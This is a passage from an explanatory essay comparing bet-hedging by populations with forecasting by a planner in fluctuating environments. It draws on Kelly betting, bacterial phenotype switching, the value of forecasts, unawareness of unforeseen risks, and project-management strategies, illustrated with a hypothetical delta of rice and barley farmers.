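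Knowing which direction to change in is worth far more when many things have to be right at once. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a model in which an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation is a step in a random direction that helps if it ends nearer the optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) extends this model to a gradually changing environment. If each step is a fifth as long as the remaining distance to the optimum, half of the steps help when only one trait matters. With a hundred traits, only about one in six helps, because nearly every step that improves some traits worsens others. A population without foresight therefore produces many failed variants, most of which a planner can avoid if its model points even roughly the right way. Lo and Zhao's model has only one dimension,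 so it probably understates the value of good foresight. It also overstates how easily a planner gains that foresight, because its trials always help.

Finally, the climate in the model changes only once, so a manager who reaches the right mixture never has to leave it, and what one generation learns stays true for the next. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) tested what happens when earlier learning can stop being true, using simulated robots built from soft blocks. The robots' bodies evolved over 100 generations, and each robot learned to move its body during its lifetime. In some runs, robots passed on the control settings they had learned. In others, they passed on only the settings they were born with, slightly altered by random mutation.

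Inheriting what earlier generations had learned helped robots on rough ground that changed at random between generations, at every rate of change, presumably because walking over one set of bumps is much like walking over another. Inherited learning hurt when the robots had to travel left in one generation and right in the next, since each robot inherited a skill for going the wrong way. Adding a sensor that showed the required direction made it the better method again. Robots without inherited learning could still learn for themselves, so this is not a test of selection alone. But it shows that inherited learning can become a disadvantage when successive environments demand opposite behaviour and the robots can't tell which is required.

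## Spreading bets versus predicting in a changing environment

When conditions keep reversing, no single behaviour stays right for long. An agent can try to predict what is coming and prepare for it, or it can prepare for several outcomes and accept that some of the preparation will be wasted. Biologists call the second approach *bet-hedging*, which means spreading a population or resources over several behaviours so that some part does well whatever happens. The delta households can hedge without intending to, because their seed sacks already contain a mixture. The manager can hedge too, and she can also buy a forecast. Whether the forecast gives her an advantage depends on how good it is and how well she knows its faults.

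### Why the likelier bet ends in ruin

The all-barley family loses everything in its first wet year, but its mistake isn't obvious, because sowing only barley gives the largest expected harvest every year when dry years are more common and both crops yield equally well in their own season. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, illustrate the problem with a race between two horses that win equally often. A bet on horse A triples if A wins, a bet on horse B shrinks to half even if B wins, and a bet on the losing horse is lost. A gambler who puts everything on A multiplies her money by 1.5 per race on average, so after ten races her average fortune is about 58 times her original stake. But that average comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 times the stake, since she has nothing in all other cases.

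The average over all possible histories is therefore a poor guide to the one history she will live through. Each race multiplies her fortune by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Over a long run of races, her growth rate will be close to the expected logarithm of the factor in nearly every history.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, applied this reasoning to a gambler who reinvests her winnings. By the same reasoning, a family in the delta grows fastest when f, the share of its seed that it sows as barley, equals p, the chance of a dry year. Sowing slightly more barley raises the dry-year term of its growth rate, p log f, at the rate p/f and lowers the wet-year term, (1 − p) log(1 − f), at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − f). Growth is fastest when these two rates are equal, which happens only at f = p. With more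 than two kinds of year, the same argument assigns each kind a share of the seed equal to its probability, a strategy called *proportional betting*, or Kelly betting.

The yields don't affect the best mixture. Even if barley yielded ten times as much in a dry year as rice does in a wet one, the best share of barley would still be p, because a higher barley yield multiplies the dry-year harvest by the same factor whatever the mixture.

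Hedging does not guarantee growth. In the race between A and B, a gambler who has no information and must stake everything does best by betting half on each horse, but her fortune still shrinks by about 39 per cent per race. If she knew each winner in advance, it would grow by about 22 per cent.

Hedging is not always worthwhile, and is mainly a defence against mistakes that are fatal or close to it. Suppose the right crop yields three seeds and the wrong crop yields one instead of none. If 60 per cent of years are dry, the family should sow 70 per cent barley, and if more than 75 per cent are dry, it should sow only barley. In the symmetric case that Rivoire and Leibler work out, mixing stops helping once the odds on the more likely state exceed the ratio of a good yield to a bad one, which is 3 to 1 here.

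In some colonies of genetically identical bacteria, a small fraction of cells lies dormant and survives an antibiotic that kills the rest. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, model a growing cell as one that doubles in clean conditions and dies in the antibiotic, while a dormant cell neither multiplies nor dies. If the antibiotic is present in a fraction p of periods, and p is below a half, the dormant fraction that maximizes long-run growth is 2p. With antibiotic in one period out of twenty, a colony should therefore keep a tenth of its cells dormant, which gives long-run growth of about 64 per cent per period. A colony without dormant cells doubles every period until the antibiotic arrives, but has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred periods.

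Over short periods, families that sow only one crop often come out ahead. If 60 per cent of years are dry, an all-barley family has about one chance in thirteen of meeting five dry years in a row. If it does, it will have about thirteen times as much seed as a family of the same original size that sowed the ideal mixture. *Stochastic and Information-thermodynamic Structures of Population Dynamics in Fluctuating Environment* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2017) derives general formulas for how likely an inferior strategy is to beat the best one over a limited time through luck. A visitor who copied the delta's richest families after five dry years would be copying those most vulnerable to a wet year.

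Lacoste and colleagues estimate that luck stops dominating after roughly (σ/Λ)² periods, where Λ is the long-run growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of growth in a single period. For a family that sows the ideal 60 per cent barley, with seed that yields only two for one, luck dominates for about a century.

Variety among households is also not enough by itself. Suppose 60 per cent of families sow only barley, 40 per cent sow only rice, and their children always copy them. The delta has the ideal mixture, but only for one year. A dry year leaves only barley families, and the next wet year wipes them out. The lineages that last are those that sow both crops, or whose children sometimes switch. Selection destroys the mixture, so something has to keep recreating it, as the muddled sacks do automatically. Lacoste and colleagues add that the rate of switching can itself evolve towards the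 best value, so that a population comes to match the frequency of good and bad periods even though none of its members knows that frequency. They warn that this may not hold for organisms that reproduce sexually.

### When to sense and when to switch at random

An organism that can sense current conditions doesn't need to keep some of its offspring in the wrong state, but it has to build and run a sensor. Kussell and Leibler (2005), in *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments*, compared organisms that sense and respond to changes with organisms that switch between behaviours at random. They found that random switching can do better when the environment changes infrequently. A sensor uses resources in every generation but helps only when conditions change.

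Random switching has two drawbacks of its own. In each generation some offspring switch into the wrong state, and after each change of environment the population must wait for the few members already in the right state to multiply. Faster switching produces more misfits but shortens the wait. In Kussell and Leibler's model, the best rate of switching from one behaviour to another is the probability that the matching change of environment comes next, divided by the average duration of the present environment. If dry spells last a hundred generations on average and are always followed by wet spells, about one barley grower in a hundred should switch to rice in each generation.

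The model also gives a limit on how much a sensor can slow growth and still be worth having. Suppose the right behaviour outgrows the wrong one by 1 per generation on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.7, and conditions last a hundred generations on average. Over each spell, a population that switches at the best rate loses about 1 on that scale to misfits and about log(100/2), or 3.9, to waiting. The total is about 4.9, or 0.049 per generation. A sensor that allows an instant response avoids both losses, so it is worth having if running it lowers the growth rate by less than 0.049. If conditions last a thousand generations, the limit drops to about 0.007.

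The sensor is worth less when the response is slow. It is worth more when several different conditions might follow the present one, because random switchers then have to divide themselves among all of them. The approximation behind these figures assumes that the population has time to settle between changes, so it does not cover an environment that changes every generation, like the weather in the delta. Kussell and Leibler also left out how the switching rates would evolve.

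### Random switching that evolved in the laboratory

Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, review an experiment in which random switching appeared in a bacterium that had not visibly switched before. The researchers founded twelve lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in vessels of still broth. After three days they spread a sample of each line on plates, where cells grow into visible colonies. They excluded every colony that looked like the founder and used one colony of the most common new type to start the next vessel, which they kept shaking. Three days later they again excluded the founding type, picked one colony of a new type, and returned to still broth. This procedure imitates an immune system that recognises and destroys the common form of an invader, so that a rare form it has missed rebuilds the population.

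For eight rounds, the lines changed their appearance through new mutations. In the ninth, two of the twelve lines produced bacteria that kept switching appearance without further mutation. Their colonies were either opaque or translucent, and a colony of either kind gave rise to both. Most cells from opaque colonies had a thick capsule, while most cells from translucent colonies had none. The researchers found no sign that these bacteria mutated more often in general.

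The researchers traced one of the two switching types through nine mutations, each responsible for one change of appearance. The last was in *carB*, a gene for part of an enzyme that cells need to make certain components of DNA and protein. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009) reports that this mutation changed one letter out of 6.7 million. It also caused switching when the researchers put it into the original ancestor, so it worked without the earlier mutations. But it could spread only because those mutations had left the switching type's immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain.

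Selection can therefore produce a hedging mechanism within a few weeks, from a mutation that probably makes an enzyme work less well. The experiment's design cannot show which part of the routine was responsible. The researchers believe that excluding the common type favoured new types, and that restarting from a single colony removed the disadvantage of producing misfits, but they say this is "not proven". A later mathematical model by Libby and Rainey supports their explanation, showing that switchers that start out rare can take over under such a routine even when switching slows their growth. Rainey and colleagues also describe a *Salmonella* experiment in which seven rounds of alternating selection produced no new switchers, so alternation alone may not be enough.

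The routine also differs from bad weather. In Libby and Rainey's model, it hardly mattered whether the new forms suited their surroundings, because being different was enough to survive. Whether a flood in the delta destroys the barley does not depend on how many families grow it. The experiment also did not pit switchers against bacteria that could sense or predict what was coming, even though still and shaken broth alternated on a fixed timetable that a planner could have learned. The experiment is good evidence that blind variation can produce bet-hedging, but it does not show whether bet-hedging beats foresight.

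### What a forecast is worth

Suppose now that wet and dry years are equally likely, that the wrong crop again yields nothing, and that a forecast issued before sowing is right 80 per cent of the time. Without it, the manager does best to sow half barley and half rice, and her growth rate is log m − 0.693, where m is again the yield of the right crop. With it, she sows 80 per cent of her seed as the crop that suits the predicted weather and 20 per cent as the other. Her growth rate is then

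log m + 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = log m − 0.500.

The forecast adds about 0.193 to her growth rate, or roughly 21 per cent more seed each year, so it is worth having only if instruments and staff lower her growth rate by less than that. She must also keep hedging, because if she sowed only what the forecast recommended, she would lose everything the first time it was wrong, on average in the fifth year.

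The figure of 0.193 is also the *mutual information* between the forecast and the weather, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Uncertainty here means entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes, and the forecast lowers it from 0.693 to 0.500. Kelly's central result was that, at fair odds, a gambler's capital can grow no faster than her private channel transmits information about the winners.

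A forecast adds less when mistakes are survivable. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) study populations in which individuals in the wrong state grow more slowly than the rest. They measure growth on a scale from 0, when individuals' states are unrelated to the environment, to 1, when everybody is always in the right state. In the symmetric version of their model, getting 80 per cent of individuals into the right state requires 0.28 bits of information, the same amount as the manager's forecast carries, and achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain. The other 40 per cent requires a further 0.72 bits. This relation holds when the overall proportions of states stay fixed, and they discuss dormant cells as a case in which it has limits.

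Their model also shows that a population can carry information about its environment even when none of its members senses anything. If conditions change slowly, selection can partly substitute for sensing, though with a delay, because the fitter type has time to become common and the make-up of the population then reflects the present environment.

### How far to trust the forecast

So far the manager has known exactly how good her forecast is. Suppose instead she thinks it equally likely to be right 80 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. She would then expect it to be right 65 per cent of the time, so under proportional betting she would sow 65:35. The table shows how her growth rate would change compared with ignoring the forecast.

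| Share sown as the forecast advises | If it is right 80% of the time | If it is worthless | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores it) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% (doubts it) | +0.139 | −0.047 | +0.046 |
| 80% (trusts it) | +0.193 | −0.223 | −0.015 |
| 100% (stakes everything on it) | eventual ruin | eventual ruin | eventual ruin |

A manager loses more by trusting a worthless forecast than she gains by trusting a good one. If she always sows 80:20, she comes out ahead on average only if the chance that the forecast is good exceeds about 54 per cent. If she instead adjusts her bets to that chance, she gains something whenever it is above zero, although the gain is tiny when the chance is small. She can always fall back on 50:50, so a free forecast makes her expected growth lower than a hedger's only if she trusts it too much.

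The average gain of 0.046 depends on her doubts being accurate, which is a large assumption. If her forecast is in fact worthless, sowing 65:35 lowers her growth rate by 0.047 every year. If the forecast were worse than worthless, and right only 20 per cent of the time, the same split would lower her growth rate by 0.233.

She can keep a record by dividing the estate in two, sowing one half 80:20 and the other 50:50, and replanting each half from its own harvest. However long she continues, she will have at least half as much seed as if she had followed the better rule from the start. Her total shortfall in log terms is therefore at most log 2, or 0.693, less than four years' gain from a good forecast.

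She can even start without knowing how often dry years occur. *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model* (Despons, Peliti and Lacoste, 2022) analyses a gambler who learns the probabilities by Laplace's rule. In the delta, this means sowing a share (n + 1)/(t + 2) of barley after t years, n of which were dry. With two crops, her total shortfall compared with someone who knew the probabilities grows only as half the logarithm of t. By the hundredth year the annual loss has shrunk to about 0.005. The manager in Lo and Zhao's model lost that much every generation from a slightly wrong target, but here the loss keeps shrinking. With ten kinds of year and ten matching crops, there is more to learn, so the shortfall grows nine times as fast, or ninety times if each year's weather also depends on the last. The result requires that the probabilities stay constant or change slowly, and that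 the gambler knows the possible outcomes in advance.

Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023) argue in *Playing it safe* that someone with only a short record of past conditions should lean towards even bets. They simulated three colonies of bacteria that remembered only the last five periods and exposed them to a single dose of antibiotic during a long run of good conditions. The colony that matched its bets exactly to its memory had stopped producing resistant cells, and the antibiotic wiped it out. The most cautious colony lost the fewest cells but grew slowly, and the moderately cautious one later overtook it. By Laplace's rule, a colony that remembers five good periods in a row would still keep one cell in seven resistant.

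Selection can produce a similar compromise without reasoning about probabilities. Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals*, gave simulated organisms two heritable traits, the probability of entering a protected state after a warning and the probability of entering it without one. Protection slowed growth but helped them survive stress. When every stress came with a warning but some warnings were false, the best organisms responded to only some warnings and never protected themselves without one. When every warning was true but some stress came unannounced, the best organisms responded to every warning and also sometimes protected themselves at random. With both kinds of error, they responded to some warnings and sometimes protected themselves without one.

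As warnings became less reliable, the best strategy shifted from responding to them towards protecting at random. The share of cases in which the best organisms protected themselves needlessly rose from 11 per cent with the most reliable warnings in the comparison to 28 per cent with useless ones. The share in which they faced stress unprotected stayed between 1.5 and 2 per cent.

Arnoldini and colleagues also found that the value of caution can depend on what others do. When they divided the environment into patches with limited room, organisms that survived a disaster in their patch could fill the space left by the dead, and more random protection evolved. The advantage faded as cautious organisms became common. In the delta, a family that keeps some rice while its neighbours sow only barley can take over the neighbours' land after a flood, but it gains little if everyone else has kept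 rice too.

### One investor and many households

The arithmetic so far applies whether a planner or a population does the hedging, because the same growth equations describe both, as Rivoire and Leibler show. An investor's capital corresponds to the population, her assets to the behaviours of its members, and the returns on the assets to the numbers of offspring. Each year, the amount in an asset, or the number of individuals with a behaviour, is its assigned share of the previous total multiplied by that year's yield. If everybody receives the same signal and only the right behaviour survives, mutual information limits the signal's value to both the investor and the population. A forecast printed in the newspaper can add at most 0.193 to the growth of the manager's estate, and the same limit applies to the households.

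The equivalence no longer holds when individuals perceive the environment separately. Suppose that each household has its own barometer, right 80 per cent of the time, and that the barometers err independently. Each household sows the crop its barometer indicates. Every year, wet or dry, about 80 per cent of the seed sown is of the right crop. The households' growth rate is log m + log 0.8, which is 0.470 higher than if they sowed half and half. A shared signal of the same quality could raise it by at most 0.193.

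No household in this example hedges or doubts its barometer. A single household that acted this way on its own would be ruined within a few years, but because the households err in different places, their separate mistakes spread the bets of the population as a whole. Rivoire and Leibler find that when sensors are accurate enough, the best rule for an individual is to treat its own reading as perfectly reliable. If one of the two states occurs only a tenth of the time, "accurate enough" means wrong less than a tenth of the time. With worse sensors, individuals should sometimes ignore a signal that the rare state is coming. (The calculation assumes that survivors, or their descendants, refill the fields of the ruined, as bacteria would.)

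The population does better here because it has hundreds of barometer readings, while the manager has one. If she put a barometer in each field and ordered the foreman there to follow it, her estate would also gain 0.470, with no change to her goal. She could do better still by collecting the readings before deciding what to sow. With the right proportional bets, three independent barometers would add 0.412 to her growth rate, four would add 0.479, and ten would add 0.648. The limit is 0.693, the gain from knowing the weather for certain. A central planner therefore needs only four readings to grow faster than any number of households that each act on their own.

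The manager has to collect the readings, combine them correctly and pay for the barometers, while the households don't need to communicate at all. The households may therefore do better in a delta where messages travel slowly, or where field hands tell the manager what she wants to hear. Bacteria have no manager, so separate sensing may be the only arrangement available to them.

Both calculations hold only if the barometers fail independently. If all of them came from one workshop and shared a fault, four hundred households would sow the same wrong crop in the same year and lose everything. A manager who treated the readings as independent would do little better. Four hundred matching reports would leave her almost certain of the wrong answer, and proportional betting would then have her put nearly all her seed on it. If she suspected a common fault, she could sow some of the other crop,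 whereas households that each trusted their own barometer completely would sow none of it.

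## Possibilities missing from the planner's model and from the population

The forecasts and barometers in the delta all concern whether the coming year will be wet or dry, which somebody had already thought to ask. Suppose a trader's boat brings in a fungus that kills rice in wet years. Nobody in the delta has heard of it, no instrument measures it, and neither the manager nor the households have set land aside to guard against it.

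Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006), in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*, distinguish unawareness from two milder conditions. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can measure their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under *unawareness*, nobody has considered the outcome that matters, or the factor that brings it about. Engineers call such factors unknown unknowns, or "unk unks". Sun Microsystems, for instance, began developing Java to control household devices, but it became a programming language for the World Wide Web, which did not exist when the project started.

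The manager can cope with unknown probabilities by using Laplace's rule, but only if she knows what kinds of year there are.

Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, give a test for whether a list of events is good enough. Let ω stand for the full state of the world, A for a plan, and Π for the payoff. A list is adequate if any two states that fall under the same event pay the same, whatever the plan:

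Π(ω₁, A) = Π(ω₂, A) for every plan A.

The manager's list, "wet" and "dry", covers every possible year. It fails the test because a wet year with the fungus and a wet year without it both count as "wet", although rice yields a full crop in one and nothing in the other. She could study the list for a long time without noticing that this distinction is missing, because every year fits one of the two categories.

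The arithmetic of hedging cannot supply it. With several kinds of year, each with probability pᵢ and each requiring its own crop, the growth rate is

log m + Σ pᵢ log fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of seed suited to that kind of year. If fungus years have a probability of one in a thousand and no seed suits them, their term in the sum is 0.001 × log 0, which is minus infinity. The manager's own calculation leaves the term out, so it shows healthy growth until the year the fungus arrives.

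Sowing a thousandth of the estate with a resistant crop would protect her and reduce an ordinary harvest by only a tenth of one per cent, but she does not know which plant to sow, or that she needs one. As Pich and colleagues say, a team cannot compute an expectation or a variance for events that lie beyond its understanding. It can only shift probability among the events already in its model.

### Survival as a test that needs no list

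The main reason to expect the households to cope better is that they never listed the possibilities. If one family's rice happens to have a thick husk that keeps the fungus out, that rice survives even if nobody knows what a fungus is.

Pich and colleagues find the same advantage in biology. An organism's genes work like a plan drawn up from the history of its species, and the plan may fail when something outside that history occurs. Some animals can revise their behaviour within a lifetime, but learning uses a lot of energy, and the biologists they cite estimate that only about 5 per cent of species can do it. Other species produce many varied offspring, and having more variants improves the chance that one survives. Fast-breeding bacteria with high mutation rates have colonised hot sulphur vents on the sea floor and cracks in Antarctic ice.

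In a similar argument about markets, the economist Kerber sets out Friedrich Hayek's idea of competition as a discovery procedure, in which nobody knows the best product beforehand, firms try different ones, and customers' choices show which are better. The process generates knowledge that no participant had, and its success may depend on how many different things the firms try.

These examples include only lineages that survived. The bacteria in the sulphur vents descend from lineages that happened to have a suitable variant, and lineages without one left no descendants there to count. A population can therefore do without a list of threats, but it may not contain the variant it needs.

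### A zero share and a zero probability

The objection to the households' advantage begins with the resemblance between selection and belief that appeared earlier in the case of the slow-learning manager. When selection acts alone, each type's share of the population changes by the rule

new share = old share × (the type's fitness ÷ average fitness).

The corresponding form of Bayes's rule is

new probability = old probability × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall probability of the evidence).

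*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) credits Harper and Shalizi with independently recognising the equivalence between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches the two term by term, with the population's make-up in place of the prior probabilities. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as natural selection, without variation, in a fluctuating environment.

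Selection multiplies each type's share of the population, and updating on evidence multiplies each hypothesis's probability, so a share or probability of zero stays at zero. If no sack in the delta contains resistant rice, selection can't produce any. Likewise, if the manager gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability.

Ordinary years make the problem worse for both the households and the manager. Shalizi proves that, under certain conditions, selection drives a population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness, and he notes that the population loses diversity on the way. A century without the fungus therefore leaves the households with the rice that grows best in its absence, and the manager confident in the best of her incomplete models.

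Researchers disagree about how deep the resemblance goes. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), the biologist Frank complains that the analogy has so far done little more than match labels. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* adds that many processes of proportional growth have this form without being inference. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also points out a formal difference: a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, while in ordinary Bayesian updating the likelihood of the evidence does not depend on what else one believes.

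None of this answers the objection to the household example, because that objection depends only on the multiplication. More importantly, the equivalence holds only for infinite populations without mutation, while real populations are finite and do mutate.

Populations are at a disadvantage because they are finite, so a rare variant can disappear entirely. Suppose that resistant rice yields 5 per cent less than ordinary rice when there is no fungus, and that it starts as 10,000 seeds in a stock of a million. After about 180 years, the expected number of resistant seeds is down to one, and the resistant type can be lost if a bird eats that seed. A manager whose confidence in an idea shrank at the same rate would still assign it a small positive probability, which strong evidence could raise again. She can also keep the idea in a notebook without losing anything.

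### What mutation adds

Mutation works in the households' favour. If q(j→i) is the chance that a seed of type j produces type i, the rule becomes

new share of i = Σⱼ (share of j × fitness of j × q(j→i)) ÷ average fitness.

The sum can be positive even when the old share of i was zero, so types can appear or return.

How much this helps depends on what the population needs. Suppose that a single genetic change makes rice resistant, that it occurs in one seed in a million per generation, and that resistance again reduces the yield by 5 per cent. Selection removes resistant seeds while mutation replaces them, and the two balance when the resistant share equals the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage, which is 0.000001/0.05, or one seed in 50,000. A delta with a billion seeds would therefore have about 20,000 resistant ones before the fungus arrived, without anyone having planned to keep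 them. A delta with 10,000 seeds would usually have none.

If resistance requires two such changes together, each with the same disadvantage and each useless alone, the share of seeds carrying both is the product of the two individual shares. The expected number of resistant seeds among the billion then drops from 20,000 to 0.4. Large populations therefore carry nearly every variant that is one change away from their current form, but very few that require two harmful changes.

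A planner who believes that the true hypothesis may change from year to year will move a little probability from each hypothesis to the others before looking at the new evidence, so her beliefs will follow the equation above. This keeps her from permanently ruling out any hypothesis on her list, but it doesn't add to the list, because each q moves probability between two hypotheses already on it.

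The biologist's equation has the same restriction, but it only describes the rice. Real rice can mutate into forms that no biologist has listed, and those forms will still be exposed to the fungus. A person must formulate an idea before she can give it a probability. This difference between the two ways of adapting comes from variation in physical things rather than from selection. The rice population is also limited to forms that mutation can produce. No mutation in a rice field will produce a tuber, but a manager who read about a resistant tuber grown on another continent could order some.

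### What "something else" adds

The manager might admit that her list is incomplete and reserve some probability for an entry labelled "something else". Philosophers call this a catch-all.

Suppose that in her model rice fails in only one wet year out of a hundred. She gives a catch-all, "something else", a probability of 1 per cent and assumes, for want of a better figure, that rice would then fail in half of all wet years. By Bayes's rule, one failure raises the probability of the catch-all to 34 per cent, and a second failure in the next wet year raises it to 96 per cent. By then she knows that her model is missing something, which she would not have learned without the catch-all.

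She still does not know what to plant. How quickly the alarm goes off also depends on the figure of one half, which she invented. Had she chosen a tenth, two failures would have raised the catch-all's probability only to 50 per cent. She also has to fix the figure in advance, because a catch-all adjusted to fit each harvest afterwards would soon become more probable than every real model she had. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) observes that a hidden factor affecting everything can explain any data, and gives God's will and conspiracy theories as examples.

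Economists have looked for ways to do without the invented numbers. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete but cannot name the models she is missing. If she could name them, she would give them some probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent in the same framework remains certain that the truth is among her current hypotheses, even after surprises have repeatedly forced her to abandon earlier ones. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes Ortoleva's 2012 proposal, in which the agent follows Bayes's rule after events she anticipated but reconsiders her starting beliefs when she sees something sufficiently unlikely. This gives the manager a way to notice that her model may be wrong without adding a catch-all, though she has to choose how unlikely an event must be before she reconsiders.

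Once she has identified the fungus, she must fit it into her beliefs. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, a principle that *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) traces to Karni and Vierø among others, she keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. If she had put dry and wet years at 60 and 40 per cent, and now gives fungus years 10 per cent, the old figures become 54 and 36. The principle is sensible when the discovery has no bearing on the old odds, but it provides no way to choose the 10 per cent.

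A catch-all needs a value as well as a probability, and recent philosophical work has concentrated on this further difficulty. The debate arose over longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view, argued in 2025 that unawareness is much like ordinary ignorance, and that an agent can assign a probability and a value to everything she has not thought of. Critics such as Joe Roussos ask how she could arrive at that value. She cannot assume that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. Past technologies have often had unforeseen harms, which is a reason for pessimism. But people may also notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, which would be a reason for optimism, and nobody knows how to weigh the two considerations.

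Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, following a suggestion by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, recommend looking at how the unforeseen consequences of similar decisions turned out. This is good advice for the manager. If one in five of the new crops in her records brought a pest that nobody expected, she has a rough idea of what "something else" will do to the next one. The advice is much less useful for effects centuries away, because there are few comparable cases. Greaves and MacAskill themselves remark that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably not have thought of promoting science.

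A population can adapt without anyone valuing its variants beforehand, because survival determines which ones remain. However, the survivors may no longer feed the delta.

### Parallel trials or learning along the way

Managers of novel projects face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Pich and colleagues sort the managers' options into three types. *Instructionism* means making a plan in advance, with responses to a list of possible events. *Learning* means noticing signals that the current model cannot explain, changing the model, and planning again. *Selectionism* means pursuing several approaches and keeping the one that turns out best, so the payoff is the highest of the individual payoffs.

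They suggest that these are the only fundamental strategies, because three billion years of evolution have produced the same ones and no others. This is weak evidence, since they sorted the biological examples into their own categories. The division is still useful because it separates trying many things from learning, which are often hard to tell apart in the households' success. People can try many things without learning why any of them works, and they can also learn from a single attempt.

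Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, compared the two by simulation. They treated problem solving as a local search on a rugged landscape, where each point is a combination of choices, such as a crop, a sowing date and a depth of irrigation, and its height is the payoff. A team that searches locally changes a little at a time, keeps improvements, and stops when no small change helps. If the choices do not interact, there is one peak and every search reaches it. More interaction, which Sommer and Loch call complexity, creates more peaks and makes a search more likely to end on a poor one.

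The model represents unawareness by hiding some factors from the team. In Loch and colleagues' restatement, N factors determine the payoff, but the team knows of only n. It unknowingly treats the rest as fixed at default values, which generally differ from the real ones. In the delta, "no fungus" would be such a default. A team using selectionism runs several independent searches and picks the best result. A team using trial-and-error learning runs one search and revises its actions, and even its targets, as it discovers hidden factors.

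Sommer and Loch found that when there are hidden factors, learning does better than parallel trials if the team cannot run the trials in realistic conditions. For example, if a manager tests twenty methods on plots that the fungus cannot reach, she will pick the one that works best without fungus. If she instead tries one method in the open field and changes course when she encounters the fungus, she is at least responding to real conditions.

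They also found that when some factors are hidden, the best number of parallel trials may fall as complexity rises. The standard result, which assumes no hidden factors, is that the number rises, because finding a good peak among many takes more searches. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006) explain the difference in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*. When factors hardly interact, ignoring one of them does not spoil decisions about the others. If the fungus took a tenth of every crop, tests without it would still rank the methods correctly. But ignoring a factor that interacts strongly with the others can make those decisions worthless. If the fungus kills early-sown rice and spares late-sown rice, what the tests showed about sowing dates is wrong.

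A calculation much simpler than their simulation shows how the two effects work against each other. Let the true payoffs of the trials follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between a trial's test score and its true payoff. If the manager picks the trial with the highest of n test scores, her expected gain over a single trial is ρ × σ × eₙ, where eₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The value of eₙ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Suppose each trial reduces her payoff by 0.1.

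| Situation | Spread of payoffs (σ) | Correlation of tests with reality (ρ) | Best number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, nothing hidden | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Complex, nothing hidden | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Simple, some factors hidden | 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Complex, some factors hidden | 2 | 0.3 | 4 |

Complexity widens the spread, which makes extra trials more valuable, but when some factors are hidden, it also makes the tests less informative. Complexity can therefore favour fewer trials, but it doesn't always. If the correlation in the last row were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the best number of trials would be seven, and complexity would again favour more of them.

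When unawareness and complexity are both high, Loch and colleagues note that learning through a single attempt can get stuck on a mediocre peak, even after substantial changes. Parallel trials then do best, provided the team can keep them all going until the hidden factors become known. *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, by Sommer, Loch and Dong, reports the same pattern among 58 startups in Shanghai. Planning was enough when uncertainty and complexity were low, learning had the highest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high, and parallel trials were preferable when complexity was also high and the firm could delay its choice until it saw true market performance. The sample is small for so many conditions and comes from one city, but the result agrees with the simulation.

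The households' advantage is therefore that their trials take place in the delta itself, with the fungus and everything else nobody has noticed, and last until the real conditions have had their effect. Parallel trials work well under these conditions. The manager loses this advantage if she picks a winner early or tests in sheltered plots, and she could regain much of it by avoiding both. But the households' realistic tests can end in failed harvests, and a family that planted the wrong rice goes hungry.

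Parallel trials can also be combined. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs to argue that it is too simple to treat such trials as a choice between them. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways of separating the type of uranium that a bomb needs. The project used three of them, and its managers combined approaches and added new ones midway. Earlier research at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had concluded that additional parallel trials lose value rapidly beyond three or four. That conclusion holds when only one method will be chosen, but a method that would be rejected on its own may still be useful in combination with others.

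### Robust and adaptive plans

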